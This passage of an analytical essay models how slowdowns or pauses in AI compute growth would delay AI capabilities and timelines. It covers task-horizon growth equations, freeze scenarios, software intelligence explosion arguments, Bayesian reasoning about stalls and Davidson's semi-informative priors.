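| Spending stops rising | About 2028 to 2030 | Lasting slowdown to about 1.4x to 1.6x a year |
| Human-written text runs out | Late 2020s | Lasting limit, unless other data can replace it |
| Latency | Above about 3e30 FLOP | Lasting limit for current network designs |

Data and latency constraints most resemble the heat problem that ended the rise in processor clock speeds, because more money alone does not remove them. They limit the size of a single training run, but installed compute could still grow, and developers could use it to run more experiments, generate synthetic data or serve customers.

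It is harder to tell in advance whether a loss of confidence would cause a temporary pause or a long slowdown. If lenders withdrew because of a recession while AI companies were still growing, spending could recover within a few years. If they withdrew because customers would not pay for better models, the same fall in spending could be the start of Nesov's long slowdown.

Developers could run out of other companies' compute even if investors stay confident. Epoch AI calculates that for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing their compute 4x a year after that, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year. It would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, the leading developers' compute would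 keep growing, but more slowly.

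## How a pause would change timelines and the time left to respond

Slower growth in compute delays AI capabilities, but the length of the delay depends on whether better algorithms require more experiments. If they do, developers train smaller models during a hardware pause and also make fewer discoveries. If AI systems can do the research on existing chips, a pause may barely matter.

### From compute growth to time horizons

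Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the first case. They start with the time horizon, Y, as a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with researchers in place of E.

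Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments raise it, and past improvements lower it. If E grows steadily, the two effects come into balance:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are continuous, so a quantity that doubles every year grows at ln(2), or 0.69.

The next step concerns F. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, both can do so only if a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experimental compute also grow together, the result is:

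growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. METR measured a horizon that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. To sustain that rate, effective compute must grow at a continuous rate of 1.19 ÷ 0.454 = 2.62 a year, or almost 14-fold. If training compute grows 3.9x a year, it accounts for 1.35 of that, and better algorithms account for the other 1.27, or about 3.5x a year. The paper's own estimate for algorithms is 1.265, but its 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x a year.

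### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute (C), so comparing them isolates its effect. They estimated most horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

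On logarithmic scales, straight lines with a single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation in the 30 data points (an R-squared of 0.906). The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised R-squared to 0.949.

The result supports a stable link between training compute and the horizon over about four orders of magnitude. It does not test whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more disputed half of the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a surge in progress from better software alone. They also tried a version in which research needs people as well as chips. In that version, halving compute growth while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year reduced horizon growth by about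 45% instead of 50%.

### Forecasts to the 2030s

To make a forecast with the model, Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, which implied growth near the old rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. On that path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the trend.

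As in any lasting slowdown, harder milestones are delayed longer. The delays would be even longer if each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. When the researchers accounted for these shrinking gains, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Two later developments make these dates less reliable. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, and faster growth before a slowdown lets developers reach more milestones before it starts. Horizons have also lengthened faster than the earlier trend of doubling every seven months, and a doubling time of about four months fits the 2026 measurements better.

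The second development is hard to explain with the model, because compute growth has not sped up nearly as much. With γ at 0.454 and training compute growing 3.9x a year, a four-month doubling time would require algorithms to improve about 25x a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list recent estimates of 3x, 3.5x and 10x a year for algorithmic improvement. Even the highest would give a doubling time of five months.

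Alternatively, γ may be larger than the older models suggest. The essay *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute makes task length five times greater, which implies a γ of about 0.70. Algorithms would then need to improve only 5x a year, unless that slope already includes some of their effect. A commenter on the essay expects past slopes to change as developers spend as much on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers) as on the initial training with text, and expects the new trends to become visible only in 2026 and 2027.

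The arithmetic of a slowdown is still simple once someone has chosen a doubling time. A work month has about 167 hours. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 takes:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings

At four months each, that is 13.5 months. If compute growth halves and the model is right, it is 27 months.

METR (2026) points out that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so a 50% success rate is of little use for them. It also notes that another standard way of averaging human completion times would raise its estimates of task length by about 25%. A 25% longer horizon is about a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months in this example.

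### A freeze of one to three years

The formula works less well for short pauses because it implies that the horizon stops growing as soon as compute does. Developers would still run experiments on the chips they have, and researchers would keep finding improvements, though at a declining rate. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because, at current growth rates, half of it is over within months. Omitting it is reasonable for a decade-long slowdown but not for a one-year pause.

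Cunningham and colleagues give a general equation for how the growth rate of algorithms changes over time. In the simple case where compute is the only research input and stops growing, the solution is:

growth after t years = g ÷ (1 + β × g × t)

Here g is the growth rate when the freeze begins. The figures below, which do not appear in either paper, illustrate the equation with g = 1.27 and β = 1.

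| Length of freeze | Algorithmic efficiency | On trend | Time horizon | On trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3x | 3.6x | 1.5x | 3.3x |
| 2 years | 3.5x | 12.7x | 1.8x | 10.8x |
| 3 years | 4.8x | 45x | 2.0x | 35x |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress in the first year of a pause is still 65% of normal. The share would be 77% if β were 0.5 and 50% if β were 2. Growth in the horizon slows more than algorithmic progress does because training compute has also stopped growing. A freeze of a few weeks, about as long as some of the laboratories' own pauses in 2026, would hardly slow research.

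The delay after the freeze depends on whether compute returns to its old path. With β = 1, a month of research on a fixed number of chips adds a fixed amount to A. If compute resumes its old growth rate from the lower level, A equals what it would have been a year earlier, plus whatever researchers added during the freeze. That addition becomes negligible relative to A as A grows, so the delay approaches the full length of the freeze. If compute instead jumps back to its old path, the research missed during the freeze also becomes negligible relative to A, and the delay disappears.

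| Time since a one-year freeze began | Horizon behind schedule, old growth rate from a lower level | Horizon behind schedule, full catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.2 months | 8.2 months |
| 2 years | 10.6 months | 0.5 months |
| 3 years | 11.6 months | 0.1 months |
| 4 years | 11.9 months | under 0.1 months |

The catch-up column shows the fastest possible case, in which compute returns to its old path as soon as the freeze ends and developers can use it immediately. In practice, training runs would add some months.

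Most hardware pauses would be milder than this freeze. If quarterly additions of new chips held steady instead of growing, installed compute would still rise by 92% in the first year, which is 71% of its normal growth on a logarithmic scale. Developers could also shift chips from experiments to training. If OpenAI raised the share of final training runs from a tenth of its R&D compute to a fifth, it would double its training compute and cut everything else by only 11%. With γ at 0.454, the next model's horizon would be 37% longer, or about three months of progress on the seven-month trend. A company could do this only a few times before running short of compute for experiments.

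### Algorithms that need scale

A freeze could also slow algorithmic progress more than the equation implies, because some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much compute the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves compared with the older LSTM design. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the saving is 6x for a training run of 10^15 FLOP, 28x at 10^17, and about 91x at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. Some of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries therefore comes from using a few older ones at larger scales.

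Algorithmic efficiency rose an estimated 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for training runs that grew at the historical rate, doubling about every 7 months. For runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the transformer, so progress at fixed compute would be much slower in a period without a comparable invention.

These estimates concern how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, but knows of no conclusive evidence. The estimates also give little indication of how much compute a discovery needs. Researchers first demonstrated the transformer and some other major advances in runs of around 10^19 FLOP, which is tiny by today's standards. During a freeze, they could probably still find such ideas in small experiments,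 but they would have to wait for larger training runs to get the full benefit.

### A tenfold cut

War or an international agreement could take away chips that developers already use, which would be far more severe than a halt in growth. The usual formula for effective compute handles such a cut badly. Dividing C by ten for a tenfold cut would wrongly imply that today's best models no longer exist, while leaving C unchanged would wrongly imply that new algorithms improve old models without further training.

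A better approach treats capability as something that training adds to over time:

dK/dt = T × A

K is the effective training accumulated so far, and T is the training compute a developer uses each year. Cutting T slows the growth of K but doesn't reduce it. Even in a simple freeze, with the same numbers as before, the horizon would grow 2.1-fold in the first frozen year instead of 1.5-fold, because developers could keep training existing models. The actual growth is probably between these two figures, since some improvements require training a new model from scratch.

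After a tenfold cut, capability growth first drops to a tenth. It then partly recovers, because better algorithms make each remaining chip more productive. If compute stays at the lower level, the eventual slowdown is:

slowdown = (R × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

R is the factor by which the cut immediately slows algorithmic research. Suppose ten times the experimental compute makes research 2.5 times as productive, as a poll of AI researchers suggested. With β = 1, the slowdown is the square root of 25, or fivefold. If experimental compute were the only research input, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, R would be about 8.9 and the slowdown more than ninefold.

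In simulations with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will take over AI research, a tenfold cut in compute causes a median slowdown of about sixfold compared with freezing compute at today's level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown would be larger compared with continued compute growth.

Under another rule of thumb, the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to the square root of experimental compute. A tenfold cut in compute would then slow human researchers by a factor of 3.2. If AI systems did all the research, the cut would also reduce the number of AI researchers, and progress would be roughly 5.6 times slower. These slowdowns apply only to algorithmic progress, so they should be smaller than the estimates for capability as a whole. All of these estimates depend on judgments about how researchers would cope with far fewer chips, which no leading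 developer has yet had to do.

The AI Futures Model also shows how much timing matters. The milestone in one set of runs was the automated coder, an AI system that can take over an AI company's programming.

| When compute growth stops | Automated coder | From automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

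Stopping compute growth in 2027 lengthens the wait for the automated coder from three years to twelve. By 2029 only about 1.2 years of progress remain, and recent compute growth provides most of it. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that built the model, moved a median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that date is right, a stop in 2027 would come closer to the milestone than these runs assumed and would delay it by less.

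### Whether AI researchers could outgrow a compute limit

The forecasts are very different if AI systems can replace human researchers. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) represents research labour as compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. With compute held constant, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β) instead of A^(−β). If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates without any new chips.

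Even without accelerating, this feedback nearly cancels the effect of a freeze. With λ = 0.95, β = 1 and the same starting growth as before, the first year of the freeze would bring 97% of normal algorithmic progress instead of 65%. The calculation assumes that AI researchers can work without more experiments, which is the point in dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI replacing human researchers, explicitly leaves this question aside.

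Tom Davidson defended the possibility of such an acceleration in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection he addresses is that AI research depends on trying things out. A million brilliant researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would soon spend their time waiting for results. Economists express this with a production function:

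pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today's compute, labour and pace are all set at 1. If ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise the pace. With compute fixed at 1, even infinite labour cannot raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ). Epoch AI suggested a ρ of about −0.4, based on American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. The limit is 32 times if ρ is −0.2 and 1,024 times if ρ is −0.1.

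Davidson considers the lower limits implausible. Studies of factories typically compare cases where the ratio of workers to machines differs by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, or learn more from small tests. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute has little effect on the early stages of an acceleration but can still stop it later.

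A thought experiment points to another weakness in the formula. In a world with today's chips but only one slow human researcher, someone could set that researcher's pace at 1, apply the same equation and conclude that no amount of labour could make progress more than a few times faster. That would be wrong, since today's laboratories already work far faster. How much more labour could speed up progress now depends on how short of compute researchers already are. They regularly ask for more, which suggests that chips already limit them.

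Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly companies respond to this change in relative prices. Labour can make up for a shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

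The first model gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ. The second model counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because researchers may need larger tests as models grow. Its estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the model.

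The second result also depends heavily on an assumption about missing data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI used most of its 2024 R&D compute outside final training runs, which casts further doubt on the ratio.

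Davidson gives another argument against the idea that large experiments are essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If the number of these experiments were the main limit on algorithmic progress, progress should have slowed. But developers' research budgets also grew enormously, so the historical record does not show how well developers would manage with fixed budgets.

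More recent evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate on its own. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% since coding agents launched, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and the figure appears to be rising. They also quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a hardware pause, those agents would compete with experiments for the same chips.

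Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute limits at 10–40%. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. If such an explosion is possible, a hardware pause that begins after AI has taken over most research might not delay the most dangerous capabilities at all. An earlier pause is more likely to work, because research still depends on people and on growing experimental budgets.

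### Dates for the safeguards

Whether a delay is long enough depends on what has to be ready before it ends. The table lists the projected dates for a 167-hour time horizon alongside two legal safeguards. The dates are based on a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the longest METR's current tasks could reliably measure, and a doubling time of four months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | 167-hour horizon if compute growth stays on trend |
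| December 2027 | EU duties for many high-risk AI systems take effect |
| From 2028 | Illinois law requires audits of AI developers |
| February 2028 | 167-hour horizon if compute growth halves in November 2026 |
| August 2028 | 167-hour horizon if compute growth had halved in May 2026 |

A halving in November 2026 would give governments and companies about seven and a half more months. That is just enough to move the milestone from before the EU duties take effect to after. The order depends on the assumptions, since a doubling time of five months would put even the on-trend date in October 2027. The EU rules mainly cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so they would do little to stop someone from misusing a model that can work alone for weeks.

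A delay in AI progress gives people more time to respond only if their preparations are delayed by less. The EU's obligations for high-risk AI systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the first of them by 16 months, more than twice the time gained in this example. A hardware pause could encourage further postponement if officials took it as a sign that the danger had passed.

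Some preparations gain more from extra time than others. However capable AI systems are, lawmakers need months to write rules, and auditors need time to hire staff and agree on tests. Safety researchers can use the time to study existing models, but they cannot examine a dangerous behaviour that appears only in more capable ones. Researchers also need chips, and a company with too few may give its paying customers priority.

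Meanwhile, existing capabilities become easier to copy. In the one-year freeze above, algorithms still become 2.3 times as efficient, so by the end a developer who knew the new methods could match the best model from the start of the freeze with 44% of the compute. A pause at the frontier therefore gives less protection against capabilities that the leading models already have, because each month more organisations have enough compute to reproduce them.

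### When compute catches up

Rapid catch-up removes most of the extra time and shortens the warning before each new capability. In the catch-up case above, the horizon grows sevenfold in the year after the freeze, compared with 3.3-fold in a normal year. It doubles about every four and a quarter months instead of every seven. A government that plans to act once the horizon reaches a quarter of a level it considers dangerous would normally have 14 months before the horizon reached that level, but only eight and a half during the catch-up.

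Algorithms that researchers discover during the pause would add to the surge if they work better at scale. They might look unimpressive on the old number of chips and become much more valuable once larger training runs resume. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that unused software efficiency is the largest overhang in its model and the one AI systems would use up fastest.

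The cause of a pause affects how large the overhang can become. If a law or a loss of confidence stopped developers from using chips while factories kept producing them, developers could switch on a large stock within months of the pause ending. If nobody had built the factories and power plants, compute could recover only as fast as construction allowed, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger expansions take longer to build. Governments would then have more time between one capability and the next, and could follow the construction.

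## When a stall is evidence about the long run

Suppose AI progress has been flat for twelve months, and someone had thought a lasting limit unlikely. How far they should change their mind depends mostly on how often such stalls happen when there is no limit.

### A twelve-month stall

Suppose this person initially saw a 20% chance of a lasting limit, and expected such a limit to have a 90% chance of producing a twelve-month stall. Without a limit, ordinary causes such as a gap between chip generations would have a 15% chance of producing the same stall. Out of 100 such worlds, 20 have a limit and 18 of those stall, while 80 have no limit and 12 of those stall. A limit is present in 18 of the 30 worlds that stall, so after seeing a stall, the person should raise their belief in a limit to 60%.

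Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

P(limit | stall) = P(stall | limit) × P(limit) ÷ P(stall)

The vertical bar means "given". If ordinary causes produce such stalls with probability 0.5, then 40 of the 80 worlds with no limit also stall, and belief in a limit rises only to 18 out of 58, or 31%. If the stall has a known outside cause that is equally likely with or without a limit, such as an earthquake that closes the chip factories, belief stays at 20%.

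| Cause of the stall | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, and ordinary stalls are rare (0.15) | 6 | 60% |
| Unknown, and ordinary stalls are common (0.5) | 1.8 | 31% |
| Known outside event, equally likely either way | 1 | 20% |

The stall is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from its cause and from how often ordinary stalls occur (the base rate).

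The base rate is hard to know because there are few comparable years. Someone who finds 0.15 and 0.5 equally plausible should average them, which gives a base rate of 0.325 and a belief of 41%. Averaging the beliefs that result from each base rate would instead give 46%, which is slightly too high because a stall is itself a reason to think that stalls are common.

People also tend to notice a stall after watching several measures at once. Suppose an observer follows five independent series, each with a 15% chance of an ordinary stall, and a limit would affect only one of them. Even with no limit, the chance that at least one series stalls is 56%. If the observer reports only that "something has stalled", belief in the limit should rise to about 30%, not 60%.

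Some outside causes of a stall can be evidence of a limit on AI. An earthquake has nothing to do with such a limit, but a withdrawal by lenders might. If lenders would withdraw with probability 0.3 when models have stopped improving and 0.1 when they have not, a withdrawal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of a limit from 20% to 43%. An unrelated cause leaves that probability at 20% rather than lowering it, and may hide a limit, as the flood in Thailand drew attention away from the slower growth of hard disk density.

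A year without a stall is also evidence. If ordinary stalls are rare, a year of normal growth would lower the probability of the limit from 20% to about 3%. Anyone who treats a flat year as strong evidence of a limit must therefore give similar weight to normal growth as evidence against it.

### Arrival date, eventual capability and danger

A stall might change beliefs about when a dangerous capability will arrive, whether it will ever arrive, and how dangerous it would be. A pause in hardware scaling can change the expected arrival date and leave the other two beliefs almost unchanged.

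Suppose a capability appears once effective compute passes an unknown threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next six factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the median arrival is in three years. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that effective compute is now growing at a similar pace, about 12x a year.

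If a hardware pause halves that growth for one year and the old rate then returns, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude in the first year and takes another two and a half years to reach the middle of the range. The median arrival time moves to 3.5 years. The chance of arrival within three years falls from 50% to 42%, but the chance that the capability eventually arrives doesn't change.

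Forecasters often spread their estimates of the threshold over many factors of ten. Epoch AI's 2023 essay on compute described one researcher's estimate of the training compute needed for transformative AI, defined mainly as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year. The estimate centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and had a standard deviation of about three factors of ten. When the uncertainty is that wide, losing a tenfold increase in compute lowers the chance that transformative AI arrives by any given date by at most 13 percentage points.

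It is also possible that no amount of compute would be enough. Give that a probability of 20%, and spread the other 80% evenly over the six factors of ten. If a year passes and the capability does not appear, belief that it is unreachable should change as follows:

- growth on trend, so that one factor of ten has failed: from 20% to 23%;
- growth at half speed: from 20% to 21%;
- no growth at all: no change.

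If a capability doesn't appear during a hardware pause, that is weaker evidence against it than a normal year without it would be, because developers have tried less. The evidence would be stronger if capability stayed flat for several years while effective compute kept growing on trend, since that would be hard to explain without some kind of limit.

How dangerous the capability would be depends on what the system could do and on the safeguards around it. A chip shortage provides no new evidence about what the system could do, and it leads to better safeguards only if people use the extra time to improve them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance the capability is ever reached and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then 8%. If six extra months of preparation cut the 10% to 9%, the overall risk falls to 7.2%.

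A slowdown can lower the risk over a fixed period just by delaying it. With the same numbers and no extra preparation, the half-speed year lowers the chance of catastrophe within three years from 4% to 3.3%, but the eventual risk stays at 8%. Someone who follows only the three-year figure would mistake the delay for a lasting reduction.

### Counting failed attempts

A year without success is some evidence that a goal is hard. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson worked out how strong that evidence is for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable current systems were. Instead, he asked what someone should expect if they had been cut off from the world since 1956,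 when the field of AI began, and knew only how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had yet succeeded.

The traditional answer comes from the French mathematician Laplace, who asked how confident someone who has seen the sun rise many times should be that it will rise tomorrow. His rule treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (n + 2). For AGI, 64 failed years up to 2020 give a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule, applied in 1956, gives researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

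Davidson kept the method and changed the starting point. His version starts with a first-trial probability of 1/N, and with v imaginary successes, which determine how firmly a person holds the initial estimate. For the two to agree, there must be v × N imaginary trials in total. After n real failures, the fraction of successes among all trials, imaginary and real, is:

chance of success in the next trial = v ÷ (v × N + n) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

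If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, then after 50 failures the chance falls to 1 in 150 when v is 1, and to 1 in 105 when v is 10. When v is 0.1, it falls to 1 in 600. Davidson thought that change was far too large, since 50 failures are not surprising at a 1% chance each year. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

The first-trial probability matters much more. Davidson looked at how often inventions had transformed society and at 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that research fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He also looked at famous mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He considered all of these comparisons weak and settled on 1 in 300 for AGI, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A first-trial probability of 1 in 50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1 in 3,000 gives 0.5%.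 Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, also stresses that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the result.

Someone who put the chance of AGI in the first year at 1 in 300 would have lowered the yearly chance only to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. Another year of failure, with or without a stall, would lower it to 1 in 365. Their belief that AGI is impossible would hardly change either. If they gave that a 20% probability in 1956, they would have reached 23% by 2020, and one more failed year would add about 0.05 percentage points. Only someone who had expected early success would have learned much from those 64 years. If they had put the first-year chance at 1 in 10, the same 20% would have risen to 67%.

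### Trials measured in compute

Davidson counted trials in years, but also in 1% increases in the total years of work that AI researchers had done, and in 1% increases in the compute of the largest training run so far. Counting in compute reflects the view that scale drives progress. Under that definition, a hardware pause that keeps the largest training run from growing adds no trials.

The number of compute trials in a year depends on growth:

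trials = ln(growth factor) ÷ ln(1.01)

Training compute supplies 139 trials when it grows 4x a year and none when it does not grow. A complete pause therefore has no chance of success on this measure, but it also produces no failed trials to learn from.

Each definition needs its own first-trial probability. For researcher-years, Davidson chose a value that would give the same forecast as calendar years if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. To convert research into compute, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total research effort roughly doubled. A 44-fold saving is about five and a half doublings, so his central case treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of compute.

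Those inputs imply first-trial probabilities of about 1 in 1,270 for researcher-years and 1 in 6,300 for compute. The table applies these probabilities to 2021, the first year after his data end. It assumes that research effort grows 11% a year and that training compute either grows 4x or stays flat.

| What counts as a trial | Trials in a normal year | Chance of AGI | Trials in a hardware pause | Chance of AGI |
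|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1 | 0.27% | 1 | 0.27% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 10 | 0.54% | 10 | 0.54% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 139 | 1.3% | 0 | 0 |

The pause matters because it postpones compute trials. Even a full year of failed trials would lower the following year's chance of success only from 1.32% to 1.30%.

The size of the largest training run is an imperfect measure of AI hardware in general. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure. GPT-5's final run, for example, was smaller than its predecessor's, so it would add no new trials even though OpenAI was spending more on research. Conversely, a developer could keep enlarging its biggest run for a while during a halt in chip supply, and those increases would still add trials as usual.

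Davidson's forecasts for 2036 were 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on researcher-years and 15% based on compute. He weighted the three equally and, after further adjustments, arrived at 8% overall. These numbers are starting points, not current forecasts, because they leave out the most useful evidence, such as what AI systems can already do. His assumptions about compute are also out of date. In his cautious case, training compute would grow about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. At 4x a year, the rate of the early 2020s, that growth takes less than six years.

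The method also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, although AGI probably requires several advances that build on one another. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires a sequence of steps. It gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Someone who learned that many steps remain would have good reason to expect a longer wait.

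Any forecast of the form "AGI by 2036" will decline as 2036 approaches without AGI, even if nobody has learned anything discouraging. When Davidson assumed that AGI had still not arrived by 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the calendar-year version, the estimate fell from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because 11 years remained before the deadline instead of 16. The evidence from five more years without AGI accounted for less than 0.1 percentage points of the drop.

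Observers could still learn from a hardware pause which definition of a trial is closest to the truth. If capability nearly stopped improving when compute stopped growing, that would support counting trials in compute. If capability kept improving almost as before, researchers and their ideas must matter more. These outcomes may be hard to tell apart in practice. On the earlier figures for a one-year freeze, the time horizon would grow about 1.5-fold if research depended entirely on compute, and about 1.7-fold if AI researchers could largely replace extra experiments.

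### "This decade or bust"

So far the pause has been temporary, and growth has returned to its old rate. A pause would be a much stronger reason to change one's mind about the long run if the current growth is a burst that nobody can repeat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in the chapter "I. From GPT-4 to AGI" of *Situational Awareness*, under the heading "it's this decade or bust".

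Aschenbrenner once thought it unreasonable to consider AGI especially likely in the 2020s. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, he reasoned, the probability should be spread over many decades. He changed his mind because the uncertainty is about how much effective compute AGI needs, not how many years. At its best, Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s. A decade that covers so much of the possible range is much more likely to include the amount AGI needs than the decades around it.

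He also argued that most of this growth can happen only once:

- Spending can rise from millions of dollars per model to hundreds of billions, but after that it can grow little faster than the economy.
- Chip designers can adapt general-purpose chips to AI and use less precise arithmetic, but once chips are fully specialised, those gains are over.
- Companies can hire much of the world's scientific talent to improve algorithms, but then the workforce can no longer grow quickly.

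If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, "a slow slog" follows. In one version of this, Nesov projects that compute will grow 1.4x a year once spending levels off.

80,000 Hours updated the argument in October 2026. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced chip-making capacity, so after one more doubling their number can grow only as fast as companies build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. If ASML's output limited growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029, and chips became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow about 50% a year instead of at least tripling, as it has recently. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. The article puts the decisive period at 2028 to 2032.

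The table below compares the effect of such a slowdown with that of a pause. As before, the threshold is assumed to be equally likely to fall anywhere in the next six factors of ten. "Slow growth" means growth at one third of the present rate.

| Growth in effective compute | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival within 6 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 50% | 100% | 3 years |
| Half speed for one year, then on trend | 42% | 92% | 3.5 years |
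| On trend for two years, then slow growth | 39% | 56% | 5 years |
| Slow growth from now on | 17% | 33% | 9 years |

Davidson's compute trials give a similar result. If training compute grew 1.5x a year instead of 4x, each year would contain 41 trials instead of 139, and the yearly chance of AGI would drop by about 70%.

The same pattern appears in longer forecasts. In Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, the most likely year for transformative AI was 2029, but the median was 2045. The cumulative probability rose by 16 percentage points between 2030 and 2035 but by only 5 points during the 2060s. Forecasts of this shape are sensitive to a lasting slowdown because so much of their probability falls in the next few years of rapid growth.

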